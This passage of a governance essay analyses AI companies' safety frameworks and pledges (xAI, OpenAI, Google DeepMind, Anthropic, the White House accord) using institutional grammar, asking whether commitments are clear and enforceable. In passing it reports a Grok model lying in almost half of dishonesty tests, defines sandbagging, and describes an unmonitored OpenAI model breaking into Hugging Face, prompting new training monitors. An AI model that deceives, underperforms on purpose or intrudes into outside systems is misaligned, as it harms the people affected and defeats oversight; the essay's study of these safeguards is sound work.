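A precise limit can also be lenient. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit, even though the model lied in almost half of the tests. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general commitment to determine whether each risk is acceptable, so an outsider can no longer show a breach by pointing to a score.

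### OpenAI's misalignment safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. For that level, a table in OpenAI's framework lists the requirement "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" with the condition "for large-scale internal deployment". (A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions.) According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

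The framework gives OpenAI some support. In the same row of the table, the risk description includes a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track other risks. A reader might infer that OpenAI needs the misalignment safeguards only for that combination. A second table also lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

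The rest of the text favours the critics. The safeguards column mentions only one condition, large-scale internal deployment. The entry in the second table calls for the report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it could use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. That claim would be largely redundant if models that lacked autonomy needed no such protection. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, also treated cybersecurity as a trigger for misalignment safeguards, though with a "probably" in one place.

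OpenAI's reading also creates a trigger that may never be met, because the company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. A duty that depends on a capability that cannot be reliably measured needs a default for cases of doubt. OpenAI wrote one for sandbagging, in which a model does worse in tests than it would in real use. If OpenAI cannot overcome the problem, it is to use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results. It could have set a similar default for autonomy.

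Even on the critics' reading, the public release does not prove a breach. Releasing the model outside the company calls for safeguards against misuse, while the misalignment safeguards depend on how widely OpenAI uses the model internally, which outsiders usually can't observe.

### Google's "meaningful new capabilities"

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In version 3.0 of the framework, then in force, Google DeepMind wrote that it conducts a further risk assessment if a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When Midas asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again,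 the spokesperson said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown the launch to be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later with a separate model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

On an ordinary reading, more than doubling the score on a prominent reasoning benchmark is a material increase in performance. Google could reply that it tries to test models with the tools and extensions that people will add later, so its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro might already have allowed for something like Deep Think. Version 3.0 also let Google skip steps of the assessment if an earlier one was still appropriate.

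But the duty was to conduct an assessment, and Midas had asked about publication. If the additional evaluations amounted to a risk assessment, Google complied with that sentence even though it kept the results private. If they fell short, nobody outside Google could tell. Gallagher has good reason to complain about secrecy, but the published facts do not establish a breach.

Two months later, Google DeepMind made a breach harder to show. In version 3.0, it had explained the duty by noting that a material change in capabilities may undermine its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. In version 3.1, it made that explanation a second condition. A later version of a model now needs a further assessment only if its capabilities have materially increased and, in the company's words, "we believe" that the increase could materially undermine those reasons. An outsider could once have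 argued from a benchmark score alone, but would now also have to show what the company believed.

### Discretion in setting and applying triggers

The best argument for leaving companies discretion is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory" and says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit future models. Regulators of reactors and banks can set fixed triggers partly because they have decades of operating records. If a model's release depended on a single test score, a flawed test could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. OpenAI therefore treats test scores as indications and has its Safety Advisory Group consider "the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

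Rigid consequences can also distort the judgement that triggers them. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

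OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that discretion can also favour caution. Its framework calls for it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra "may have" such capabilities. By then it had begun strengthening its research security after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As of 18 August, it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold, but some Astra training continued under stricter security. Whether this response satisfied the clause depends on whether "may have" counts as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls meet a Critical standard.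 OpenAI addressed neither point in its post. Still, it accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research without waiting for proof. If the trigger had required proof, OpenAI would not yet have had to do anything.

The case against discretion is that the company making the judgement also profits from the release. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". In the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google, each company favoured a reading that let its release stand. These cases show that no independent body can settle a dispute over the wording before the model ships. They don't show how companies usually behave, because a critic chose all three and nobody writes about the releases that a company quietly delayed.

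Gallagher would separate the people who write the standards from the companies that must meet them. In American financial reporting, a nonprofit board supervised by a federal regulator, not the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply. Dean Ball, who has defended California's decision not to prescribe the content of frameworks, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. That is a good argument against writing a MASK score into law, but it does not show that xAI's own technologists should decide whether Grok has passed.

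Karnofsky's account supports outside judgement more than it supports discretion. The pressure he describes arises when a trigger has burdensome consequences for a company and the company itself judges whether the trigger has been met. Reducing the burden would relieve that pressure, and so would giving the judgement to someone who does not bear it. Even without knowing in advance where the threshold should be, companies that keep the decision can commit to naming who makes it, setting a date and publishing the reasons.

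## What happens to a company that breaks a commitment

An outsider may be able to show that a company broke a clear commitment on a known date. Whether the company then loses anything depends on the "or else", the last component of the grammar, and AI companies' commitments rarely have one.

### What counts as an "or else"

Ostrom counts a penalty as an "or else" only if it was chosen collectively, another rule or norm backs it, and somebody is responsible for watching for breaches. A minister's threat against a company in an interview does not qualify, because no body entitled to make rules for the group chose the consequence. A fall in the share price does not qualify either, because investors were always free to sell. A penalty for secretly removing a model's safeguards does not qualify if nobody has the job of checking them.

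McGinnis (2015) points out in *Understanding the Institutional Repertoire Required for Effective and Sustainable Polycentric Governance* that an "or else" assumes one actor has the role of punishing rule-breakers and another has the power to gather information. Either actor may also be punished for neglecting their job.

McGinnis also separates three kinds of loss that a rule-breaker can suffer: guilt or shame, damage to reputation, and punishment by someone whose role is to impose it. Only punishment is an "or else". Suppose that keeping a promise to pause would cost a company C. Breaking the promise saves C, but it causes the company's leaders some discomfort (G), damages the company's reputation (R), and exposes it to a punishment S with probability p. A company that weighs only these things will keep its promise if C < G + R + pS. Without an "or else", pS is zero, so G and R alone must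 outweigh C. They may, since people often follow norms that carry no penalty, but a company has more reason to break its promise when the pause is very expensive.

### Organic farming at three levels

Frantz and Siddiki treat the "or else" as a link between two statements. The "monitored statement" sets out a duty, and the "consequential statement" sets out what somebody does about a breach. They call this link vertical nesting. A consequential statement can have a consequential statement of its own, as in their example about organic farmers:

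1. Organic farmers must follow the organic farming regulations and allow regular reviews of their practices,
2. or else certifiers must suspend or revoke the farmers' certification,
3. or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation.

Each level has a different actor. A certifier who overlooks a farmer's violation also breaks a duty, and the department can act on that breach. The wording weakens towards the top, since certifiers "must" act but the department only "may". The example gives no consequence for the department if it fails to act.

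Every chain of enforcement has to end somewhere or loop back on itself, as when voters can remove the politicians who oversee a department. A company's commitment therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because someone at the top of the chain goes unpunished. It is fairer to judge the commitment by whether the chain ever reaches a person the company does not control.

The codebook defines an "or else" more permissively than Ostrom does, as a sanctioning provision in a nested statement, whether or not anyone is assigned to monitor. An analyst can use the codebook's nesting to record which statements a document links, then apply Ostrom's requirements to decide whether the link amounts to a real threat.

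### A pause is not a penalty

Many safety commitments amount to a sentence like "If the model crosses the threshold, we will pause." In institutional grammar, "we" is the attribute, "will" is the deontic, "pause" is the aim (the action the company promises to take), and the model's crossing the threshold is the condition. The sentence has no "or else", which would state what happens to the company if the model crosses the threshold and the company does not pause. Readers easily mistake the pause for the "or else" because it would hurt the company and follows from a definite event.

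Suppose a restaurant promises to close its kitchen whenever the refrigerator fails. Closing means losing an evening's income, but that loss comes from keeping the promise. The "or else" is the fine a health inspector would impose if the restaurant stayed open.

An expensive pause raises the cost of keeping the promise (C in the formula above), so unlike a penalty, it gives the company more reason to break the promise or to deny that the model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

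An analyst can code a pause as a consequence by starting from a different duty, the duty to have safeguards ready. In Karnofsky's general formula, certain safeguards "must be in place" once a model has a dangerous capability, or else the company must pause. This fits the codebook's definition of vertical nesting. It also shows that the pause is partly a threat, because an engineering team that falls behind on security knows the release will slip.

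However, the same company appears at both levels, and the chain has no third level. An equivalent rule for organic farming would require the farmer to remove the organic label from the produce after a violation, with no certifier to check. Under either reading, the commitment leaves open what happens to a company that reaches the threshold unprepared and carries on.

### What frameworks offer instead

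Companies have put several other arrangements where an "or else" might go.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What they can do | Can the company overrule them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports of non-compliance | Employees report and an officer investigates | Fix the problem or discipline staff | Yes, since the officer works for the company |
| Board review | Directors | Reverse a decision or replace executives | Executives cannot, but the board is itself part of the company |
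| Review by a trust | Trustees | Advise, and choose some directors | Yes as to the advice, no as to the choice of directors |
| Whistleblowing | Current or former employees | Inform officials or the press | No, though it can discourage them |
| Outside review | A reviewer whom the company hires | Report what they find | It can disregard the findings or hire someone else next time |
| Loss of reputation | Journalists, customers, campaigners | Criticise the company or stop dealing with it | No, but nobody has a duty to act |

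Clauses on internal reporting come closest to an "or else". Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic promised to investigate and take appropriate corrective action. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. In both cases, the response falls on a person or a procedure inside the company. If the chief executive ordered the breach, enforcing the clause would depend on the board.

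A company that honestly reports its own breach can end up no worse off. In October 2024 Anthropic chose to disclose that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than its own policy allowed, which is how the public learned of the breach. Anthropic judged that the lapse had posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and the policy set no penalty for it.

Boards have more power. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its framework, but the board can reverse them and order a different course. If the board agrees with the chief executive, the framework gives nobody else the power to object. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but not to get its agreement. The trustees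 could in principle replace directors who had tolerated a breach, but the policy did not require them to, so their power was a general check on the company rather than a penalty for breaking a commitment.

Whistleblowers can take a complaint outside the company, but the company may try to stop them. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them. These agreements had a much clearer "or else" than any commitment in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had set the penalty in advance, could impose it itself, and could easily detect a breach because the criticism would be public.

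Outside reviewers have limited independence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a third party to check, about once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic commissioned the review and did not promise to act on the findings. Such a reviewer can damage a company's reputation if the findings become public, but cannot stop a release.

These arrangements mostly supply information about a breach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that requires more than information. A competent body must be able to observe the conduct, demand a justification, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because it meets all three conditions. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory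 committees question it, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

A company's board can also do all three things, but it acts on the company's behalf. Rost describes AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs in the study, but notes that they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable models. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, though the one on consequences leaves little to dispute, because no voluntary framework gives an outside body anything like the power to order a recall.

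### Three pledges

Pledges could fill this gap more easily than frameworks because several companies sign them together, usually with a government or another convenor present. The signatories could agree on a penalty and appoint someone to impose it. The signatories of three pledges made between 2024 and 2026 did not go that far.

| Component | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
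|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Each signatory | Each of six companies | The signatory developers |
| Deontic | "commit", "should" | "committed to doing this" | Developers "will" |
| Main aims | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks are intolerable | Set up internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Build AI that is safe, honest and under human control |
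| Condition | If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | During training and deployment | None reported, so always |
| Who monitors | Mainly the signatories | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee | Nobody reported |
| Or else | None | None | None reported |

The Seoul text has the firmest wording of the three in its promise to withhold intolerably risky models, but its wording on checking compliance is much weaker. Each company promises to keep reviewing its internal accountability arrangements and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether it follows its framework. A company could satisfy that clause by saying that none do. Signatories also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except for some sensitive commercial information. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would ensure transparency and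 accountability. They provide for some transparency, but accountability by Rost's definition also requires a body that can impose consequences, and the Seoul text doesn't create one.

The Dumfries House Principles are much vaguer. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations began after King Charles III invited participants to Dumfries House in Scotland, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted the text. Signatories of the ten principles include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. They agree to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control, and to follow more general principles such as prudence, fairness and human dignity.

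An outsider would struggle to prove a breach of most of these principles. The promise of honesty could have been as precise as xAI's old limit on dishonesty, which set a maximum score on a named test. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Supporters see other value in them. The King praised the participants' "remarkable willingness to listen" despite robust debate, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the occasion to argue against building autonomous systems to which people might cede control. Critics could quote that statement if Google later builds such a system. As a code of conduct, though, the principles are largely aspirations, and a penalty clause would add little until somebody made the duties more specific.

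### The White House Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is more specific, and its structure looks at first like a chain of enforcement. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its "four layers of controls and audits":

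1. The company puts in place internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

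Press accounts differ over how strongly the document obliges the companies. Webindia123 writes that it "mandates" the layers, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says companies "should" establish them. The document's closing sentence is firmer than "should". It says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. If "are committed to" is the deontic for the whole list, as "shall" was in the American transport law, the accord contains at least four norms.

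None of them is a rule. In the organic farming example, an actor at each level above the farmer can take something away from the actor below, but in the accord the upper layers only check, report and see to repairs. A company ought to repair a faulty control anyway, so a duty to repair it is no more a penalty than a duty to pause. The accord also has no provision for a board committee that reads an alarming audit and does nothing.

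Trump called the accord "morally binding." Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also compared it to a constitution. The comparison is too generous, because constitutions usually create bodies that can act against people who break them. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

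Trump did make one remark that sounds like a threat. He told reporters that if frontier models are not used for good, "I believe we are going to nab them", and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. The remark does not meet Ostrom's requirements because he was talking about misuse, not a company that fails to hire an auditor, and because, as Mascellino observes, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for those agencies to enforce. Duball points out that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which has powers over companies that deceive consumers.

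In December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

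The dates make the accord easier to test, since on 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could sign a contract on time and have no findings for years. The board meeting commitment is weaker still, because under the wording Stan gives, a company that held no meeting could say it had aimed to hold one. LaCasse, however, describes the deadlines as binding and the committees as due by 31 January. The December list also names SpaceX, but the September signatory was its AI business, xAI, which leaves some doubt about whose board should form the committee.

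The task force is the most likely body to notice a missed deadline. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. The 120 days end in mid-February, less than two weeks after the last deadline. The task force has also commissioned a report on subjects including model control and accountability, and that report might recommend penalties. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, and LaCasse writes that the repercussions of missing a deadline, if any, are unknown.

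Even people who welcomed the accord disagree about what it achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu interprets this as treating the job as done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

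Trump argued for self-policing by saying that the models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to get into. That conflicts with the third layer, which relies on outsiders to assess whether a company's controls work. If auditors can do this for the company, they could also do it for a regulator, given the same access.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects the voluntary approach. In remarks that Duball quotes, he argues that the risks can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, "whose costs are borne by the American people". "Only" may be too strong, because an auditor's findings can lead a conscientious board to act without any outside threat. But the accord is weakest in the case Pascal identifies, where most of the harm from a release would fall on other people and most of the profit would go to the company. A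 board in that position can understand the audit and still approve the release.

The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Congress would have little to add to the grammar, because the accord already identifies who must act and what they must do. Congress could tighten the wording and add a single penalty clause covering all four layers.

### One penalty clause behind many duties

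Legislators often put a rule and the penalty for breaking it in separate parts of a statute, so anyone who codes the statute sentence by sentence can misclassify the rule. For example, the EU's AI Act forbids importers to market systems they have good reason to think unlawful. The sentence that says so has no "or else", so a coder who looks at it alone will record a norm, the same category as many of Google DeepMind's promises about its own conduct. The fines for importers are in a separate article, many pages later.

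Coding a statute sentence by sentence can greatly understate its force. A statute might impose forty duties on companies and include one clause that lets a regulator fine a company for breaching any of them. Coding each sentence separately yields forty norms, one permission for the regulator and no rules, whereas attaching the penalty to each duty yields forty rules. A researcher who used the first method to compare the statute with a voluntary framework could conclude that the statute was no more forceful.

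Nesting repairs this in two steps. Frantz and Siddiki use "horizontal nesting" for combining statements with logical operators: AND, OR in the inclusive sense, and XOR for strict alternatives. The coder first joins the forty duties with AND, and then uses vertical nesting to attach the penalty to the whole group:

(duty 1 AND duty 2 AND … AND duty 40) OR ELSE the regulator may fine the company.

A company satisfies the part in brackets only by performing every duty, so a single breach exposes it to a fine. If the coder joined the duties with OR instead of AND, performing any one of them would satisfy the brackets, and the regulator could fine only a company that had broken all forty. The organic farming example has the same structure, with two duties for farmers and one set of consequences.

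The coder still has to check what the penalty clause covers. It may apply only to certain sections or only to deliberate breaches, and it will often leave out duties that the statute places on officials, such as publishing guidance. In those cases, attaching the penalty to every "shall" would overstate the law's force. The coder should also record that the forty duties share one penalty, so that nobody counts it as forty separate penalties.

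A fair comparison treats company documents the same way. The non-compliance clause in OpenAI's framework is also a general clause, since it promises corrective action for breaches of any part of the policy. If a coder attaches it to each commitment, the framework appears full of rules by the codebook's definition. Coders can address this by also recording who imposes each "or else" and who bears it. Under the AI Act a public authority fines a company, whereas under OpenAI's clause the company corrects its own staff or procedures. A count of rules would hide this difference, which is the one that matters for enforceability.

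The penalty for breaking a duty may be in a different document from the duty itself. If a law requires a company to follow the framework it has published, as California's does, the law's penalty applies to commitments that the company wrote itself. Someone who coded only the framework would miss that penalty. But it can apply only to commitments that a company is able to break, which excludes anything the company says it "may consider" doing.

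## Coding current frameworks clause by clause

An analyst can make almost any safety framework look strong or weak by picking out a few striking clauses. Coding limits this by applying the same steps to every sentence and recording each choice, so that others can repeat the work and say where they disagree.

### From document to coded statements

Basurto and colleagues made the first attempt to code legislation with the grammar. Their procedure has six steps:

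1. Set aside titles, headings, preambles and definitions.
2. Divide the remaining text by its sections and subsections.
3. Divide the sections into sentences.
4. Fill in the five components for each sentence.
5. Classify each sentence as a rule, a norm or a strategy.
6. Split any sentence that contains more than one statement, and code the parts again.

Linking related statements comes afterwards, as a separate analysis.

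One sentence in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) needs the sixth step. When a staff member reports a possible breach of the policy, Anthropic "will promptly investigate", take corrective action "if it is substantiated", and document the report and its findings. These are three statements with the same attribute and deontic, but only the duty to take corrective action depends on the report being substantiated, so Anthropic must document even a report that proves baseless. After separating the statements, the coder can link the one about corrective action to every other duty in the policy as an internal "or else".

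The first step needs changing for company frameworks. Basurto and colleagues discarded definitions because the original grammar had no place for them. But a framework's thresholds are definitions, and the revised grammar codes them as constitutive statements. Preambles can also affect the coding. Anthropic explains in its framework's introduction that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of planned safety improvements, are "not hard commitments", so a coder who skipped the introduction might record each goal as a firm promise.

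One column of Anthropic's main table lists planned safeguards, many of which begin "We will". According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so a coder who included both would count the same promises twice. The next column lists what "a frontier developer should" do at each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, so they are not promises about its own conduct.

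The number of statements in a framework can also depend partly on its formatting. Basurto and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sentence that requires a department to carry out four tasks by the end of the year. Their procedure yields one statement if the tasks are separated by commas, but five if they are in a lettered list, because the coder then also counts the opening words. Anthropic lists six duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer in one numbered sentence, which could be coded as one statement or seven. Basurto and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping statements after coding, for example by the actor they apply to.

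### Two American laws

Basurto and colleagues tried the procedure on one law aimed mainly at individuals and one aimed at organisations. The first was a 2005 Georgia law that required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor and to report the abortions they performed. The second was the part of a federal transport law that governs metropolitan planning organisations, the regional bodies that plan roads and public transport.

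| | Georgia abortion law | Federal transport law |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4 | 0 |
| Norms | 110 | 128 |
| Strategies | 3 | 0 |
| All statements | 117 | 128 |
| Agreement on the units to code | 90% | 71% |
| Agreement on attributes | 94% | 70% |
| Agreement on deontics | 94% | 85% |
| Agreement on aims | 94% | 90% |
| Agreement on conditions | 88% | 45% |
| Agreement on "or else" | 100% | 100% |

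Two of the four rules in the Georgia law fine doctors or their agents $500 for late reports. The other two let courts order them to file a missing report or face sanctions or contempt proceedings.

The transport law has no rules under this coding, although it is binding and an organisation that ignores it can lose federal money. Basurto and colleagues counted a consequence only if the text stated it, and the loss of funding was implicit.

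The counts are more informative when grouped by attribute. In the Georgia law, 52 of the 117 statements apply to the state's Department of Human Resources, and only four apply to women or girls seeking abortions. Someone who knew the law only from the political debate would probably not guess that so much of it applies to a government department.

### Where coders disagree

Conditions were the hardest component to code in both laws. Coders tended to agree when a condition was a date or a place, but disagreed when a phrase could describe either the circumstances of an action or the action itself. Basurto and colleagues cite a requirement that planning organisations coordinate plans "that cross two MPO [metropolitan planning organisation] regions". One coder might treat the phrase as a condition, so that the duty arises if a plan crosses two regions. Another might treat it as part of the aim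 and record that the duty applies at all times.

OpenAI's commitment not to deploy "models that reach a High capability threshold" has the same ambiguity. Reaching the threshold could be a condition that triggers the ban, or part of the description of what OpenAI must not deploy. The choice doesn't change what OpenAI may do, but a researcher counting triggers would find one under the first coding and none under the second.

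The coders agreed perfectly on the "or else", but in the transport law they only had to agree that there was none. They also agreed perfectly on which statements were rules, norms and strategies. Their disagreement over conditions did not affect this, because a statement's type does not depend on its condition. If a coder finds no condition, the default condition applies.

These figures come from two coders who compared their work on sample sections. The published results are from a second round, after the coders had clarified the guidelines. People who had not worked out the guidelines together might agree less often.

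Coders will probably be less reliable at judging whether a company can decide for itself when a duty applies than at sorting clauses into rules, norms and strategies. The first judgment often depends on the clause's condition, the component on which coders agree least.

### Three levels of detail

Frantz and Siddiki's revised grammar lets analysts choose how finely to code. At the simplest level, IG Core, the coder labels the components of each statement. The revised grammar also separates the object, which receives the action, from the aim. In "publish a Risk Report", the aim is "publish" and the object is "a Risk Report".

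At the second level, IG Extended, the coder also breaks down components that contain statements of their own, such as Google DeepMind's condition that a governance body must first find the remaining risk acceptable. The coder records who decides whether the risk is acceptable, which is essential for judging how much discretion the company has. At the simplest level, the coder would only copy the whole phrase into the condition column.

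The third level, IG Logico, adds labels for meaning. A coder could label an officer as an enforcer and a fine as a sanction, then search for every sanction in a set of documents, whatever words their drafters used. The extra detail takes more work and gives coders more chances to disagree. For company frameworks, the second level is usually worth the effort when coding conditions, and the first is often enough for everything else.

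Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, describes software that reads a notation for all three levels. The coder leaves a sentence in its original order and marks each part with a symbol. Anthropic makes a promise about the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports, which are its regular public accounts of the dangers its models pose. The main part of that promise could be encoded as follows:

```
A(we) D(will) {I(keep) Bdir(our future practices) Cex(in line with this description) [OR] I(track [AND] report) Bdir(noteworthy changes [AND] deviations)}
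```

A marks the attribute, D the deontic, I the aim, Bdir the direct object and Cex an execution constraint. Other symbols include Cac for an activation condition and O for an "or else". The curly brackets hold two courses of action, and the [OR] between them means either is enough.

The notation shows what a quick reading can miss: Anthropic can keep its promise either by leaving its safeguards in place or by changing them and reporting noteworthy changes. Anthropic adds in the next sentence that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, so its firm duty is mainly to be open about what it changes.

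The coder decides what the words mean and chooses the symbols. IG Parser then checks the notation for mistakes, splits combined statements into single ones, and produces a table or a tree diagram. A second coder can use the encoded line to dispute specific choices, such as whether "in line with this description" belongs to the aim.

### Automatic coding

Coding by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate parts of it. *MAIR* (2021) describes a system that tags attributes, deontics, aims and objects in AI policy documents such as national strategies and regulations. The system finds sentences containing a word such as "must" or "should", then uses their grammatical structure to identify the actor and the action.

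These shortcuts would cause problems with company frameworks. The system skips sentences without such a word, so it would miss OpenAI's "do not deploy". It treats every sentence it does tag as regulative, so it would code some definitions as duties. It also groups "should" with "shall", so it would code many recommendations as obligations. It does not extract conditions or consequences.

Language models can handle more varied wording. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used one to turn the Asian Institute of Technology's policies into constraints that a computer can check. In one step, the model, Mistral 7B, sorted 443 rules into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and it classified 86.9 percent of them correctly. Labelling every rule an obligation would have been correct for 69.5 percent.

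Three annotators labelled the same fifty sentences and reached an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model agreed less closely with the majority of the annotators on those sentences, scoring 0.63.

The model was least accurate on permissions. It recognised 290 of the 308 obligations but only 49 of the 75 permissions, and it labelled 22 of the remaining 26 permissions as obligations. This is partly because "may" can express either permission or possibility, as in "students may leave early" and "fees may rise". The researchers had made similar mistakes, and moved twelve supposed permissions to other categories when they checked their own labels.

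When Kaewsawee and colleagues tested the model on a different kind of document, using 200 clauses from leases, its average score across the categories fell from 0.81 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Its score for permissions was 0.04. Leases often grant permission by saying that a tenant "shall be entitled to" do something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation.

Company frameworks would probably cause similar errors, since much of their meaning depends on "will", "aim to" and the bare present tense. They also contain a lot of explanation, which a model could mistake for rules. In the sample of fifty sentences, people judged that five were not rules. Mistral 7B recognised none of the five, while Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, recognised them all. Today's leading models are far more capable than either and would probably make fewer mistakes, but an analyst would still need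 to test them on company frameworks first.

The 86.9 percent figure also covers only the deontic. A model that identified every "must" and "may" would still have to work out when each duty applies, and human coders disagree about that most often.

### Which documents to code

Companies revise their frameworks often, so a coder needs to record which version they coded. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1.

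Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, is the oldest of the three frameworks and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

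A company's framework may not contain all of its safety commitments. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a monitoring system whenever it uses reinforcement learning on models at or above a capability level it calls Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new requirement has an actor, an action and a condition, but a coder who read only the April 2025 framework would miss it.

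Companies may also write separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said some of its internal practices went beyond current law. Anthropic also uses separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from its policy. A penalty attached to one of these documents does not necessarily apply to every promise in the voluntary framework.

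### Nine clauses

The table below codes three clauses from each of the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first defines a capability threshold, the second restricts the development or release of dangerous models, and the third commits the company to sharing information with outsiders. Several sentences in each framework fit these descriptions, so another analyst using them could choose different clauses.

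Each clause goes into the first of these five classes that fits:

- **Definition:** the clause defines or creates something, such as a threshold.
- **Aspiration:** no observable conduct would clearly breach it.
- **Discretionary promise:** the company's own judgement settles whether the duty applies or whether the company has fulfilled it.
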